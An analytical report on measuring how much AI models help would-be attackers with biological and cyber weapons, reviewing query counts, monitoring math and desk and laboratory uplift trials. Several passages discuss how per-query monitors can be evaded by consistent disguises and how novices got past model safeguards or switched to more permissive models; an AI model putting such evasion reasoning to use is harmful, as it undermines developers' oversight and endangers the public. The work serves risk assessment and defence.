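Clymer and colleagues acknowledge their argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause significant harm, or when the harm comes too quickly for a developer to respond. They leave the fast-moving risks to future work. They also call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally better than having no model.

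### How many queries a weapons project might need

Whether this approach can work for biological weapons depends heavily on how many answers an attacker needs. Some AI safety researchers have guessed that a catastrophic attack would take at least hundreds of queries and possibly thousands. They have in mind a small team that lacks leading experts and would otherwise run out of good ideas or get stuck in production. The assistant would give this team the expert advice that human experts would refuse to give. The team would need many hours of advice, because a question as broad as how to build a devastating weapon is unlikely to get a usable answer on the first try.

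This guess is in queries, so it must be converted to fulfilled requests to use it in the uplift model. If an attacker needs five queries to get each useful answer, 300 queries yield 60 fulfilled requests. At three fulfilled requests a day, that is 20 days of work with an unguarded assistant. A project that takes hundreds of queries may therefore last only weeks.

Monitoring works much better when an attacker needs many queries. Suppose a monitor has a 5% chance of catching each harmful query. The chance of catching a user within n queries is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 99.4% for 100 queries, 79% for 30 and 23% for five. Even a weak monitor could therefore stop most long projects, but if 200 people each made 100 queries, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one got through. The formula also assumes that the chance of catching each query is independent of the others, but a disguise that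 gets one query past the monitor may work for all of them.

The guess dates from the GPT-4 era, and the argument for it weakens as assistants improve. An assistant that surpassed human specialists might make real progress on a very broad question in one reply. Even a less capable one might supply a single excellent idea or direct the user to the right source, so one to thirty queries could be dangerous. The experts who rated Claude Mythos Preview reported no such insight, which suggests that biological projects still need extended help. For a novice, a figure in the hundreds seems plausible, but this is still a guess and a poor basis for deciding how long a developer can wait before responding.

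### Expert estimates of attackers' effort

Researchers have begun to replace single guesses with structured surveys of experts, particularly for cyber attacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which cybersecurity specialists estimated the chance that a criminal group attacking a large company would successfully create and deploy malware. The specialists were given a baseline of 25% without AI. Their estimates rose to 30–35% with the AI models of the time and to 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles.

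The scenario included attempts per year, but the specialists estimated only the malware step. The researchers used hours only to measure how hard the puzzles were. The hardest puzzle the specialists saw had taken the fastest human team five and a half hours, which is weak evidence of how long a criminal would work on an attack. Only seven specialists answered every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

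A larger study by several of the same researchers, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to measuring attackers' effort. It models nine kinds of cyber attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. AI can change all four factors in these models, whereas in Clymer and colleagues' model it can change only the chance of success at a given time.

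No single factor drove the increase in risk across the nine scenarios, which is a reason to doubt, at least for cyber attacks, that an assistant increases risk only by saving time. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The explanations given were that more attempts raise the risk of detection by the police and that attackers lack the infrastructure to carry them out. An attacker who saves time on each attack may therefore not launch many more.

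These results need caution because most of the estimates came from a language model simulating different experts. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Nine human experts gave estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while a number of attempts has no such limit. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

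*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, reports a small check on the figures for attacks without AI. The researchers replaced three of their estimates with false ones and asked an expert to review the whole scenario. In all three cases the expert's comments were closer to the original estimate than to the false one. The result is mildly reassuring, but the check involved only one expert, who knew in advance that some figures might be false.

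*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses the probability terms from UK intelligence assessments, instead of numbers, to rate how likely AI is to raise the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity of attacks. A rating of "highly likely" shows how confident the assessors are that a rate will rise, but not whether it will rise by a tenth or tenfold. The size of the rise matters in the uplift model because the number of attempts multiplies everything else in the formula. If two experts disagree about that number by a factor of ten, their estimates of uplift will also differ by a factor of ten, however carefully the developer has measured evasion time.

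## Trials at the desk: hours to days with a model

Desk trials can measure some of what experts would otherwise have to guess. The uplift model has one curve for people without an assistant and another for people with one. The control group, which usually has only the internet, gives a point on the first curve, and the other group gives a point on the second. Both points cover only written work.

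### The trials of 2024

The best-known early trials found little uplift. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (RAND, 2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest had small teams plan a biological attack, with each member allowed up to 80 hours over seven weeks. The plans of teams with a language model were not significantly more viable than those of teams with only the internet.

In the same year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. In a supervised session, they answered questions about making a biological threat. Access to the model raised average accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

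Lack of time probably does not explain RAND's result, since its teams had several times as long as participants in the later trials below. Small groups can miss a moderate effect, but the models of the time also likely had little to add. Later trials found clear gains within hours. Better models probably account for much of that change, although the tasks and grading also changed.

### Novices with several models

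A much broader trial came in February 2026 from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. ("In silico" means done on a computer.)

Ten of the 57 participants came mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology. Over two months they answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI so the researchers could compare each person's results under both conditions. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program. Each typically did one long coding task, either with AI or without.

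Participants with AI could use several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and Claude Opus 4 was added halfway through the study. Once an hour they could also ask Google's Deep Research tool to search the web and write a report. The control group used ordinary web search with Google's AI summaries switched off. All these models date from 2025, so an attacker today would have stronger ones.

Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as making novices 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an *odds ratio*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the odds ratio compares the odds in the two groups:

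odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

Here p₁ is the chance of a correct answer with AI and p₀ is the chance without it. Accuracy rose about 3.4-fold, from 5% without AI to 17% with it, while the odds rose about 3.9-fold, from about 0.053 to about 0.205. The paper's statistical model, which uses unrounded data and adjusts for differences between people and questions, gives an odds ratio of 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

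The odds ratio is close to the ratio of accuracies here only because correct answers were rare. If a model raised accuracy from 50% to 80%, the odds ratio would be 4, but people would answer only 1.6 times as many questions correctly. Multiplying a baseline chance of success by an odds ratio therefore overstates the uplift, sometimes badly.

The average also hides large differences between tasks. The table gives the average scores on four of them.

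| Task | Time limit | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments (Virology Capabilities Test) | 1.5 hours a question | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Practical work with human pathogens (Human Pathogen Capabilities Test) | 1.5 hours a question | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology design project | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% |

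The project with the most time showed no uplift. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because they gave every participant the published paper describing the method, so participants had to interpret the source but not find it. If so, part of the uplift in the other projects came from help finding the right source, which may take only a few answers. The evidence for this is thin, because only about fifteen people did the project and the researchers accidentally left a required part out of its instructions.

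Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four task sets for which the researchers had expert scores. On the virology questions, for example, the experts scored 22.2%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, while the novices had up to 90 minutes. Novices with AI might not beat experts who had the same amount of time.

### How early the gap opens

Participants submitted their best guess every 30 minutes, which gives a rough picture of when the AI helped. Three of the task sets asked people to select every correct statement from a list, and for these the researchers also counted how many selections a person would have to add or remove to reach the right answer. The group with AI was closer to the right answer at every checkpoint, so part of the uplift came within the first half hour.

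The AI group's advantage then grew on most task sets, including the pathogen questions and the DNA fragment task, as its scores kept improving while the control group's barely changed. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sustained benefit from longer interaction, and they don't name a point where it levelled off. The long virology project was again the exception, and the AI group's scores on it fell slightly over time.

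This pattern at first resembles the chess player's curve, with an early jump followed by smaller gains. But participants could stop after half an hour without real progress, so an average taken late in a task may mainly describe those still making progress. That would make the later help look more widespread than it was.

The paper reports less about queries than about hours. The researchers' software logged every message except those to Deep Research, but the paper gives only the split among models (a third went to Gemini 2.5 Pro). It doesn't report how many messages a person sent per correct answer, which a developer would need to know to convert these hours into requests.

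### One prompt or a long exchange

The trial also provides some evidence on the value of further queries, because Zhang and colleagues gave the short questions directly to the models, with one prompt per question and no follow-up. If long exchanges added to what the models could do, novices with AI should have scored higher than the models alone.

Novices with AI often scored lower than the models alone. On questions about molecular biology methods, the models scored 49.2% and the novices 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, the models scored 60.5% and the novices 42.2%. On the pathogen questions, both scored about 41%. A novice who pasted each question into a strong model and submitted the first reply would have beaten the average participant on the first two sets.

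This could have happened because participants spread their messages over many models, some weaker than others, or because they second-guessed the answers. About 83% tried to verify a model's answers, and about half expressed doubt about which model to believe. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score better. Although checking is usually sensible, novices who can't tell right answers from wrong ones may reject correct ones.

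When a question has a single correct answer, much of the uplift can come from the first query, and further queries help only if the person can judge the replies. A limit on the number of queries would do little to stop someone from getting such an answer. A whole project raises many questions, so this result doesn't mean that one query is enough to complete it.

The main evidence that long exchanges help comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields. Novices with AI scored 27.8% on it, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone and 10.7% for the average model. Zhang and colleagues think this suggests that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended problems. However, the novices could also search the web, which may explain as much of the gain as the conversation does. A few of them found questions from the exam online, and the researchers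 then stopped collecting data for it early.

Longer exchanges may also help people to catch mistakes. When the researchers asked participants what had helped most, 35% of responses were about explaining concepts, 25% were about finding information and only 12% were about spotting errors. Yet when an AI model classified the participants' notes, corrections of major errors were 37 percentage points more common with AI. That estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from about 6 to 67 points. If it is roughly right, participants underrated help with spotting errors, which is the kind that depends most on follow-up questions.

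Participants in a desk trial also get no sign that they are wrong. Those with AI who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for equally confident people in the control group. An attacker who acted on such answers might find some of the errors when an experiment failed, but each failure would add to the time he needed.

### How little the safeguards slowed novices

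The novices used models with safeguards, so the trial also gives some evidence on how long it takes to get past them. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty evading the safeguards, and conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce this kind of use.

The figure is weaker than it looks because it comes from an AI model's classification of free-text notes, in which participants didn't have to mention refusals. The same classification found an "LLM refusal" in the notes of 22% of the control group, who had no model. The percentages are also consistent with 77 sets of notes, more than the number of participants, so they probably count some people more than once. Many of the questions resemble ordinary laboratory problems, which a developer may want its model to answer.

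Still, most participants probably did not struggle for long without complaining. When the researchers gave the long virology project to four models directly, two refused most or all of the prompts. A person with access to several models can take a refused question to another one, so evasion time depends on the most permissive model that is good enough for the task.

### Planning trials with safeguards removed

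Anthropic's trials don't count the time an attacker would spend evading safeguards, because the participants use versions of the models without them. The trials measure what a person could gain if he had already got past every refusal.

One of the earlier trials tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to a survey of AI developers' tests by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon, one group with the model and one with only basic internet resources. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift in Anthropic's trials of this period as notable. Based on this trial and other tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 could significantly help people who have basic technical training, and it released the model under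 stricter safeguards.

The virus-recovery trial of Mythos Preview, which used a checklist of 18 fatal errors, is part of a second series of trials. The participants were biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience. The table shows the average number of fatal errors for participants who used each model.

| Model | Calendar days allowed | Average fatal errors (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 8.4 |
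| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 5.6 or 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | 4.3 |

(Anthropic's system cards give two slightly different figures for Opus 4.5.) The conditions changed along with the models, so the steady progress that the table seems to show, with one setback, may not be due to the models alone. Anthropic acknowledges that the extra days may explain some of the difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. The control groups allow a rough estimate of how much. Besides counting fatal errors, graders gave each protocol an overall score. Participants with Opus 4 scored 49.8%, which was 1.82 times their control group's score, so the control group must have scored about 27%. Participants with Opus 4.5 scored 66.8%, or 1.97 times their control group's score, so that group must have scored about 34%.

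When the time allowed rose from two days to four, scores rose by six or seven points among people without AI and by 17 points among people with AI. If the extra time helped both groups equally, it accounts for more than a third of the apparent improvement from one model to the next. This estimate is rough because the trials used different people and the groups were small.

The worse result for Opus 4.6 is equally hard to interpret. Its ten users had the same 16 hours of working time as the ten who used Opus 4.5, but over three days instead of four. The fairest comparison is between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, because both groups had 16 hours over three days. The twelve participants with Mythos Preview made 2.3 fewer fatal errors on average than the Opus 4.6 group.

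Those 2.3 errors are only the gain over the previous model. Anthropic uses a 2023 baseline, with six people who had only the internet as a proxy for it, and Mythos Preview's users did significantly better than that group.

Anthropic's threshold for a worrying result changed during the series. For Opus 4.5, the company said in advance that an average below 4.5 fatal errors would be an important signal. For Mythos Preview, it set the threshold at 1.8, so the model's average of 4.3 didn't count as worrying, though it would have under the old threshold. There is a reasonable case for the lower threshold, since a single fatal error is enough to ruin the procedure, and Anthropic had called the old one highly conservative and said it might change. Still, a comparison of the system cards should include the number of errors as well as whether each model crossed the threshold.

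Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five protocols as an agent, without a biologist. These averaged 4.0 fatal errors, about the same as the protocols written by biologists who used the model. As in the Scale AI trial, people who worked with the model for hours did no better than the model alone, though here they were trained biologists.

### Trials of ideas and whole plans

Writing a protocol for a known procedure mainly tests whether people can assemble published knowledge. In other trials, participants had to design something new, and the uplift was less impressive. To test Opus 4.6, Anthropic split twenty molecular biologists with doctorates into a group with AI and a control group, and gave them up to 20 hours over three days to design novel biological workflows. The group with AI scored about twice as high. However, the graders did not broadly agree that any plan was highly creative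 or likely to succeed, and people with Opus 4.6 did no better than people with Opus 4.5.

Ten biologists each had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological agent. Graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed. They considered the results similar to those with earlier models. The graders had to judge how much of each plan's quality came from the model, which is harder than comparing the plans with ones written without it.

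For Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic replaced the lone biologists with teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a person skilled at using language models. This made the trial more realistic, because a serious group of attackers could divide its work the same way. The five teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but every plan still had critical gaps. In a parallel trial, seven chemists with the model and three without it worked separately on plans involving novel chemical agents. The model provided significant uplift over the control group, though problems of scale and untested physics remained obstacles to the plans.

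In a harmless exercise from the series, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist pairs outperformed all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the strategies would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI, with an average of 72.5.

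Sixteen hours is two working days, so the graders' estimate of 72.5 days implies that the work went about 36 times faster with AI. Each pair had two people, so if one person would have needed the 72.5 days, the ratio per hour of labour is about 18. Nobody did the exercise without AI, so both ratios depend on the graders' guess about how long it would have taken. The saving also applies only to the design, because growing and testing the plants would take as long as before.

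The result suggests that a model can largely make up for a missing specialist on paper, at least when someone skilled is asking the questions. Anthropic's chemistry testers reached a related conclusion, that users got more help from the model when they had more expertise and worked harder to get it.

### What a time limit does to the result

A time limit can make uplift look smaller than it is, because the result leaves out any gains that would have come after the trial ended. In the Scale AI trial, the scores of people with AI kept improving over time on most task sets. A 16-hour trial can't show how much an attacker would gain from three months of advice.

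A time limit can also make uplift look larger than it is, because people without the model might catch up if they had longer. The model would then only have saved time. The control groups in the protocol trials improved by about 3.3 points for each extra day. At that pace, the group that had four days would have matched the users of Opus 4.5 after about ten more days. Progress would probably slow down, so ten days is more an illustration than a forecast. A ratio such as 1.97 could therefore reflect a delay of a week or two, or a level the control group would never reach. The novices in the Scale AI trial look more like the second case, since those without AI barely improved, although they had only hours.

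More time with a model doesn't guarantee more help. Testers of Mythos 5 reported that it lost track of constraints over long sessions, gave different estimates of the same quantity in separate sessions, and recovered poorly when they pointed out its mistakes. Anthropic expects that better software and prompting can fix some of these faults. Until then, a user may have to use some later queries to correct earlier answers.

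A trial of this kind establishes an upper bound on the time needed for a gain. If biologists write much better protocols after 16 hours with a model, that gain takes no more than 16 hours, and a developer that bans a user on the third day will be too late to prevent it. The bound applies only to the protocol. Anthropic notes that even a perfect protocol would leave a large gap between the text and its execution, since this kind of work is hard for experts too. Measuring how long a person needs to turn help into a working experiment requires laboratory trials.

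### The problem of small panels

Small samples limit nearly all of these results. None of the twelve biologists who used Mythos Preview produced a protocol free of fatal errors, but if the true success rate were 10%, a group of twelve would still have no successes 28% of the time (0.9¹²). Even at a true rate of 22%, this would happen about one time in twenty. The difference between 0% and 22% matters a great deal for a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

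The error counts are more reassuring than the absence of successes, because all but two of the participants made at least four fatal errors, which suggests that few came close. A trial of twelve people can yield much more information if it records how far each person was from succeeding instead of only whether they succeeded.

Some outside reviewers have made a similar complaint about the evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, the September 2026 model. They agree with Anthropic that the model probably can't replace the rare expertise needed for a novel weapon. But they object that this conclusion relies heavily on the subjective judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. They add that no third party appears to have checked the conclusion, and they want larger panels and independent assessments. They also doubt that trials that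 need so much expert time can keep pace as models improve faster.

Anthropic also runs automated tests alongside its human trials. In one, a model must predict how well unfamiliar RNA sequences will work and then design better ones. Anthropic compares its scores with those of 57 skilled people, a far larger group than any in its uplift trials. But automated tests have time limits too. In this one, the people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens. The reviewers estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources, and suspect that the model would score higher with more.

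Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, lists automated biological tests but no human uplift trial. Automated tests are quicker than trials to repeat with each new model, but they involve no human user, so they can't measure how many queries or hours a person would need.

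## The laboratory trial: eight weeks of help with real experiments

A good protocol is of little use to an attacker who can't carry it out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with the practical work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their trial, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran near Boston in the summer of 2025, is the largest of its kind and the best public record of how people use models over weeks instead of hours.

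The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had at most two weeks of laboratory experience in the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours each weekday over eight weeks, or 39 sessions.

Participants had five tasks, which together imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence. The first was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were growing human cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The last was measuring an amount of RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method themselves and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they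 liked.

The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. The models ran without safety classifiers, so participants probably spent little time trying to get around safeguards, although a model can still refuse a request because of its training.

### Few people finished, with or without AI

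The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four people in the model group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). This is no sign of uplift, but so few people succeeded that the estimate is very uncertain. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), which is consistent with the models cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or more than doubling them.

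| Task | Internet only | With AI models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The model group did better on four of the five tasks but worse on the core tasks combined. Participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so anyone who succeeded at both cloning and virus production had completed the core tasks. In the model group, 12 people succeeded at cloning and 14 at virus production, but only four at both. In the internet group, 14 succeeded at cloning, nine at virus production, and five at both. If success at the two tasks had been independent, about two people in each group would have managed both. More did, probably because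 capable people tend to do well at different tasks.

The internet group's lead therefore depends on one person. Active Site's summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of people to complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it, but far fewer succeeded. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is decent evidence against a very large effect, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

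The researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that access to AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (If the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies in that range.) The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%.

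The analysis that produced the 1.42 also estimates a ratio of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Multiplying 1.42 across the three tasks would wrongly suggest that AI makes a novice nearly three times as likely to complete them all. The 1.42 is for a hypothetical new task, and the core tasks include cloning, where AI did not raise the success rate.

Even the upper end of these estimates is small compared with the desk results. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

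### Further along, and sooner

Final success is a crude measure when most people fail, so Hong and colleagues divided every task except the warm-up into steps, such as starting the task and requesting the correct materials. They recorded how far each person got. The model group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, all except the last step of cloning.

That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who reaches the fifth step has also passed the first four. A few capable people can therefore put their group ahead at several steps. A separate analysis avoids this problem by using only the furthest step each person reached. In that analysis, the probability that AI helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

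Getting further helps an attacker only if he can eventually finish. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who reach the later steps are more likely to finish. This is plausible for someone who ran out of time, but less so for someone who got stuck on a problem the models couldn't solve.

Cloning seems to have involved many problems of the second kind. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than the internet group did, but the two groups were about equally likely to request the correct ones. The models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and reagents.

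The clearest gain was in cell culture, where participants took an average of 39.3 days without AI and 33.3 with it. These averages count anyone who never succeeded as having taken the full 53 days available, so the six-day gap reflects both faster success and more people succeeding. If dropouts are ignored, the figures imply that those who succeeded took about 28 days on average without AI and 24 with it.

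The difference between typical participants was larger. Half of the model group had succeeded by day 31, while the internet group took until day 45. The difference was smaller on the warm-up task, where the median was two days for the model group and three for the internet group. Too few people succeeded on the other tasks for the trial to provide much evidence about time saved.

The cell culture result also depends on which participants the analysis includes. Among all participants, the difference in success rates is just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). The second comparison is closer to the effect on an attacker who persists, but it is less reliable because the people who stayed in each group may have differed in other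 ways.

### About 850 prompts per person

Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day. People in the trial attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions, which works out to about 850 prompts and 148 hours in the laboratory for each participant with AI. At the same daily rate, someone who attended every session would have sent about 900 prompts in 156 hours. Both prompt totals assume that the daily average includes days on which a person sent nothing. If it doesn't, the true totals are lower.

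Participants averaged one prompt every ten minutes, but their total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. The heaviest user used about 38,000 tokens per session, nearly as many as the gel electrophoresis student in the earlier example exchanged with her chatbot in a month.

The people who barely used the models still count in the model group, including two who withdrew within 48 hours without using them. The trial therefore measures the effect of giving people access. If the models help, the effect on people who use them is probably larger.

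These totals give rough bounds on how many queries uplift takes. By day 31, when half of the model group had succeeded at cell culture, an average participant would have sent about 500 prompts. Many of those prompts were about other tasks, so the number needed for cell culture alone was probably much smaller. About 850 prompts were not enough for 95% of the novices to complete the whole core sequence.

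That result fits the guess that a novice would need at least hundreds of queries for a catastrophic biological project. The guess may even be low, because the trial's tasks were easier than a real project. But the result only covers what novices could do with models from mid-2025. With a better model, they might need fewer prompts to solve the same problem, or might solve problems that they could not have solved with the older models, however many prompts they used.

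### Why 23 prompts are not 23 useful answers

The figure of 23 prompts a day counts something different from the three fulfilled requests a day assumed in the uplift model. A participant may use a prompt only to ask for clarification, repeat a question after a poor answer, or ask something that a search engine would have answered just as well.

The two figures could easily describe the same behaviour. If a useful answer takes about eight prompts, 23 prompts a day yield about three useful answers. If it takes two, they yield eleven or twelve, and a developer that assumed three would badly underestimate how fast a novice can use help. The number of prompts needed for a useful answer is unknown and probably differs between tasks. Participants readily obtained step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but a long exchange about cloning could end with the wrong DNA sequence.

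Participants also had only four hours a day and could not use the models at home. At the same pace, a person working for eight hours would send 46 prompts. But the participants were working on several tasks, and someone with a single project might run out of questions while waiting for an experiment to finish.

The trial's chat logs could help settle this. Experts could sample the conversations, group the prompts that pursue the same question, and judge whether each question received a useful answer. This would give developers an estimate of useful requests per day based on real laboratory work, which they could use instead of a placeholder. However, the estimate would come from students doing harmless tasks, who had no reason to limit their questions or hide their purpose.

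### Did heavier users do better?

Hong and colleagues found no significant relationship between tokens used per session and success in cell culture, the only core task with enough successes to test. They take this as evidence against a simple dose effect, in which more use of the model leads to better results.

The evidence that heavier users succeeded more often is weak, partly because the estimate is imprecise. A person whose token use was well above average (by one standard deviation) had 1.39 times the average user's odds of success, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 2.73. Since 69% of the model group succeeded at cell culture, these odds imply a success rate of about 75% for a heavier user, but the data are compatible with anything from 61% to 86%. The trial was too small to show whether the difference was real.

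The other problem, which a larger sample would not fix, is that participants chose how much to use the models. Someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for help, so heavy users may be the ones having the most trouble, and comparing them with light users could hide a real benefit. On the other hand, diligent people may both ask more questions and work more carefully at the bench, which would make the models look more helpful than they are.

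Tokens are also a poor measure of how much help a participant received. Each participant's total covers all the tasks, so someone could have used most of their tokens on cloning and very few on cell culture. Even a perfect count of useful answers might not correlate with success if the first few dozen gave people most of what they needed. The models would then have helped a great deal, but the heaviest users would have gained little from their extra prompts.

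A better test would randomly assign participants to different limits, such as five prompts a day, twenty prompts a day or no limit. Any difference in success between the groups would then be due to the limit, apart from chance. Such a trial would directly measure how much a ban or a cap on use reduces novices' success, though it would need many more participants than this one.

### What sets the pace

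Laboratory work and waiting took up most of the eight weeks. If writing a prompt and reading the reply takes two minutes, 23 prompts take about 46 minutes, or a fifth of a session. Over the whole trial, each person would have spent 28 hours actively using the models. The two minutes are an assumption, but even at four minutes per prompt, participants would have spent most of each session on other things.

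Cells need time to grow between steps, and no answer from a model can speed that up. When participants sent assembled DNA away for checking, the results took up to 24 hours. If an experiment failed, they had to begin again, often with another wait of several days.

The models could save elapsed time by preventing failures. In cell culture, the median number of attempts people needed fell from four to three. Each attempt takes days because the cells have to grow through several rounds, so avoiding one failed attempt could account for much of the six-day gain.

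*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a much smaller pilot, in which ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. The task took about three days, including overnight waits. Five people had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet.

On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five in the internet group, which had no AI. Five of the six failures came on the second day, three in the internet group and two in the AI group. Anyone who failed that day and started again had lost two days. The groups were far too small to show uplift, and experts helped participants in both groups when they were stuck. Participants also complained that o1's long answers slowed them down.

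Hong and colleagues removed some delays that an attacker would face. They supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and simplified some of the work. An attacker would have to find a place to work and order what he needed, and each missing item could delay him until it arrived. But in other ways the trial was slower than a real attempt could be. Participants worked only four hours a day and could not study the tasks at home, and the RNA task did not open until session 23. A determined attacker could work many more hours each week, although this would not make his cells grow faster.

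### What the UK's tests add

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the kinds of help a novice would want in the laboratory. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes a study in which people without a scientific background wrote protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with AI as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI also had models write protocols themselves and confirmed in a laboratory that a selection of them could work. A model can produce such a protocol in seconds, while a human expert needs several hours.

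A model can therefore write much of a protocol in a single reply, but AISI notes that non-experts generally find protocols hard to follow. This may explain why uplift on written protocols is much larger than any uplift in Hong and colleagues' trial, though the two studies used different tasks and measures.

AISI's evidence on troubleshooting is more relevant to how uplift accumulates, because a person can ask about a fault only after it appears. On questions about common experimental problems, the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts, who scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry. In mid-2025, models also began to beat experts on questions that included photographs, such as one of a dish of bacteria. A novice with such a model could photograph a failed experiment and ask what had gone wrong without knowing the technical terms.

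These scores measure the quality of advice on questions that someone has already framed. A novice at the bench may not notice the fault, or may photograph the wrong thing. AISI reports that novices with AI succeeded at hard tasks in its internal laboratory studies, and that those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. It gives no numbers and does not say how novices without AI did.

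AISI's result on heavier users is compatible with Hong and colleagues' null result, because Hong and colleagues' best estimate also favours heavier users. AISI's finding has the same weakness, since a person whose experiment is going well gets further and so has more to ask about. Together, the two studies don't establish how large any dose effect is.

AISI's test results on cloning are consistent with the trial's. The models could find the DNA sequences that a design required but struggled to complete the design, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order. More prompting by a novice would probably not have helped, because the limit was in the models' abilities.

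### How far the result carries

The most obvious objection to the trial is that its models are old. One of its co-authors, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, points out that developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. He proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether quicker tests are still reliable. The trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and he considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.

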